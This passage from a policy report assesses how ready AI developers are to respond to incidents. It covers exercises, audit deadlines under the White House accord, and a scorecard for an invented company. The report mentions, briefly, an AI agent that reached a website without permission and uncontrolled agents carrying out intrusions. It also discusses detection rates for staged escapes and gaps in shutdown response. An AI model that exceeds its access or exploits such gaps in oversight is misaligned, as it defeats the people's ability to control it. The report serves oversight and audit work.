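Passing once proves little. If staff succeed in ten unannounced call-outs out of ten, the true failure rate could still be as high as 26% at 95% confidence, because

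(1 − 0.26)¹⁰ ≈ 0.05.

After 30 successes in a row, the limit falls to about 10%. Tern could therefore run a large exercise once or twice a year and test steps that take little effort, such as phone calls, every week or two.

### What AI exercises have covered so far

CISA held its first AI tabletop exercise in June 2024. More than 50 experts from government and industry spent four hours at a Microsoft office in Virginia responding to a simulated cyberattack involving an AI system, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Conducts First AI Cyber Incident Response Exercise*. They looked for ways to share information and for weaknesses in their response plans. CISA promised a second exercise and a playbook, and it held the exercise in San Francisco that September and published the playbook in January 2025.

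CISA limited the scenario to threats to the confidentiality, integrity or availability of systems and data. Like Australia's crisis plan, it therefore did not cover a model that helps someone design a biological weapon. Experts discussing how to share information also have an easier task than executives deciding whether to switch off a product.

In-Q-Tel, a non-profit investor that works with US intelligence agencies, runs 60-minute role-play sessions built around a difficult decision. In one, a data scientist discovers bias in a tool for detecting faked videos while officials are relying on it to judge a video with grave international consequences. Nobody has attacked the tool. According to Brennen's slides, 95% of 169 publicly reported AI incidents between 1988 and 2021 were unintentional. That sample predates today's agents and excludes incidents that stayed secret, but it is a good reason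 to run some exercises without an attacker.

RAND has rehearsed a more extreme case in its "Robot Insurgency" scenario, which it described in 2025. Participants played the president's senior security advisers during cyberattacks by AI agents that nobody controlled. Their choices depended heavily on who they thought was responsible. The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face suggests that working out who was responsible was a good problem to practise, since OpenAI took more than a week to recognise the agents as its own.

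Developers have disclosed less. OpenAI's statement to Axios about its exercises is too brief for outsiders to judge the results. A company could publish the date of an exercise, the roles of those who took part, the number of faults found and how many it has since repaired, without describing any weakness that an attacker could use. Without such disclosure, even the people expected to carry out the plan may never learn what went wrong, as happened with Cygnus.

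### Audit as a second test

An institution usually designs its own exercises and grades its own performance. In an audit, an outsider checks the evidence, though the institution normally chooses and pays the auditor.

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX accepted audits in principle when they signed the White House's AI accord in September 2026. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up the White House's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

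In December, the companies agreed on deadlines. By 31 December 2026, each is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum standards for those controls and will "aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

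The order of these dates is awkward because a company can hire its auditor a month before it has any minimum standards to audit, and its board committee can review compliance on the day the standards take effect. The early dates are still useful, since hiring takes time and an auditor who arrives early can influence the standards. But a press release on 31 December announcing a team and an auditor will be evidence only of those appointments, not of the result of an audit.

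The audits may also be narrow in scope. The controls are meant to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. That wording describes control incidents well, but an auditor who followed it closely might never check whether a thief could copy the weights or whether anyone would respond if a bank reported an attack.

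*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. Industry insiders expected a major AI event in 2027, before the first compulsory audit. The White House is considering whether to make its accord binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Making it binding soon could close that gap.

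### Will auditors test capability or only documents?

An auditor of AI readiness can either read about a capability or see it demonstrated. American accountants learned the difference in the 1930s, when the drug company McKesson & Robbins reported about $10 million of stock that did not exist. Its auditors had checked the paperwork without visiting the warehouses. Watching companies count their stock then became a standard part of an audit.

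| What the developer claims | Evidence from documents | Test of capability |
|---|---|---|
| Staff can stop a model at any hour | A duty roster and signed authority | The auditor picks an hour, and the officer on duty stops a test copy |
| Staff would notice a theft | A list of alerts | Approved testers copy out a dummy file as large as the weights |
| An intruder can't erase the logs | A policy on storing logs | A tester with an administrator's password tries to erase them |
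| The government would hear quickly | A contact list | The auditor asks someone to call the number at night |

The first audits will probably rely mostly on documents. Reviewing documents costs less than testing, and a company that pays for an audit has little reason to ask for one it might fail. A reviewer without access to a company's internal systems, as Anthropic said was the case with RAND, can do little more than read documents and conduct interviews.

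Testing everything also carries risks. A test that stops a real service can harm customers, and an auditor who knows exactly how a company protects its weights becomes a target for spies. Using test copies and dummy files avoids most of the harm to customers, and auditors can watch the company's staff run a test without taking the details with them. Auditors can test against the practices that NIST, the NSA and CISA published in October, which include staged escapes.

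Accounting firms are already advising boards on the accord. *What boards need to know about the White House Accord* (Smith, Link and colleagues, 2026), written for EY, calls for directors to oversee AI more actively. Such firms know how to sample records and stand up to a finance director, but they would need hackers and machine-learning engineers to attempt a theft or an escape. A board can tell from the contract which kind of audit it is buying. If the contract includes no right to run unannounced tests, no access to logs and no promise that the auditor will report directly to the board, the company is paying for a review of its documents.

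### A scorecard for an invented developer

After a year of drills, Tern's board wants to know whether the company is ready, so its staff produce six measurements. The figures and targets are invented for this example.

| Measure and target | Result | How Tern could game it | How an auditor could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours to reach someone who can stop a model: 0.25 | Median 0.2; slowest 6 | Call on weekday mornings, or warn people first | Choose the times, including holidays |
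| Hours to stop every copy: 1 | 50 of 52 copies in 0.7; the last two after 70 | Count only the copies on its own list | Compare the list with records of what its computers are running |
| Hours to notify government: 4 | 31 | Start the clock when lawyers confirm the incident | Start it at the first alert |
| Planted thefts and escapes that watchers notice: 90% | 70% (14 of 20) | Plant obvious ones, or tell the watchers the date | Have outsiders design and time them |
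| Corrective actions closed on time: 90% | 85% (34 of 40) | Move deadlines, split easy tasks, or count a memo as a repair | Use the original dates and repeat the failed step |
| Decision-makers who took part in person: 100% | 63% (5 of 8) | Count anyone who joined the call for ten minutes | Check who made each recorded decision |

The board should look at the slowest response and the share that met the target, because the median can hide a serious delay. Tern made 12 unannounced calls, and the median response time was 0.2 hours, or 12 minutes. Nine people answered within that time, so 75% of the calls met the target, and two took half an hour. On a Sunday in August, however, nobody with authority answered for six hours. In the earlier example, a thief with a fast connection needed less time than that to copy the weights.

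Tern's measured time to notify government depends heavily on when the clock starts. In May, one of its agents reached an outside website without permission. The first alert came at 6 p.m. on a Friday, lawyers confirmed the incident at 10 p.m. on Saturday, and Tern called the government at 1 a.m. on Sunday. The call came 31 hours after the alert and three hours after the confirmation. A manager could report the three-hour figure without falsifying anything, and Tern would appear to have met its target.

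Corrective actions take the most work to check. Tern closed 34 of 40 on time, or 85%, but nine of those met their deadline only because someone had moved it. By the original dates, Tern closed 25, or 63%. An auditor then retests ten of those 25 and finds that two of the repairs don't work. If the rest fail at the same rate, only 20 of the 40 faults, or 50%, have a working repair that arrived on time, although ten retests are too few for a precise estimate.

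Retesting a large enough random sample of closed actions would make false claims of completion risky. Suppose a company has marked 200 actions as closed, but 10% of them are unfinished. An auditor who retests 20 at random has about an 89% chance of finding at least one unfinished action. The company can't know which 20 the auditor will choose, so its safest course is to finish the work.

Tern should resist combining the measurements into one score. A response needs every step to work, so a high mark for attendance can't make up for a theft that nobody notices. If the results in the table are typical and independent, the chance that Tern's watchers notice an incident and then reach someone with authority within 15 minutes is

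0.70 × 0.75 ≈ 53%.

Together, these results mean that Tern would fail to begin its response on time in almost half of all incidents, though each might pass for a near miss in a board paper. The cheapest improvement is to fix the call-out. Adding a second deputy for weekends might raise the success rate of that step from 75% to 95% within a month, and the combined rate to 67%. Raising detection from 70% to 90% as well would take the combined rate to 86%, but it would probably require new monitoring and staff to watch it, so Tern should order that work in the same week.
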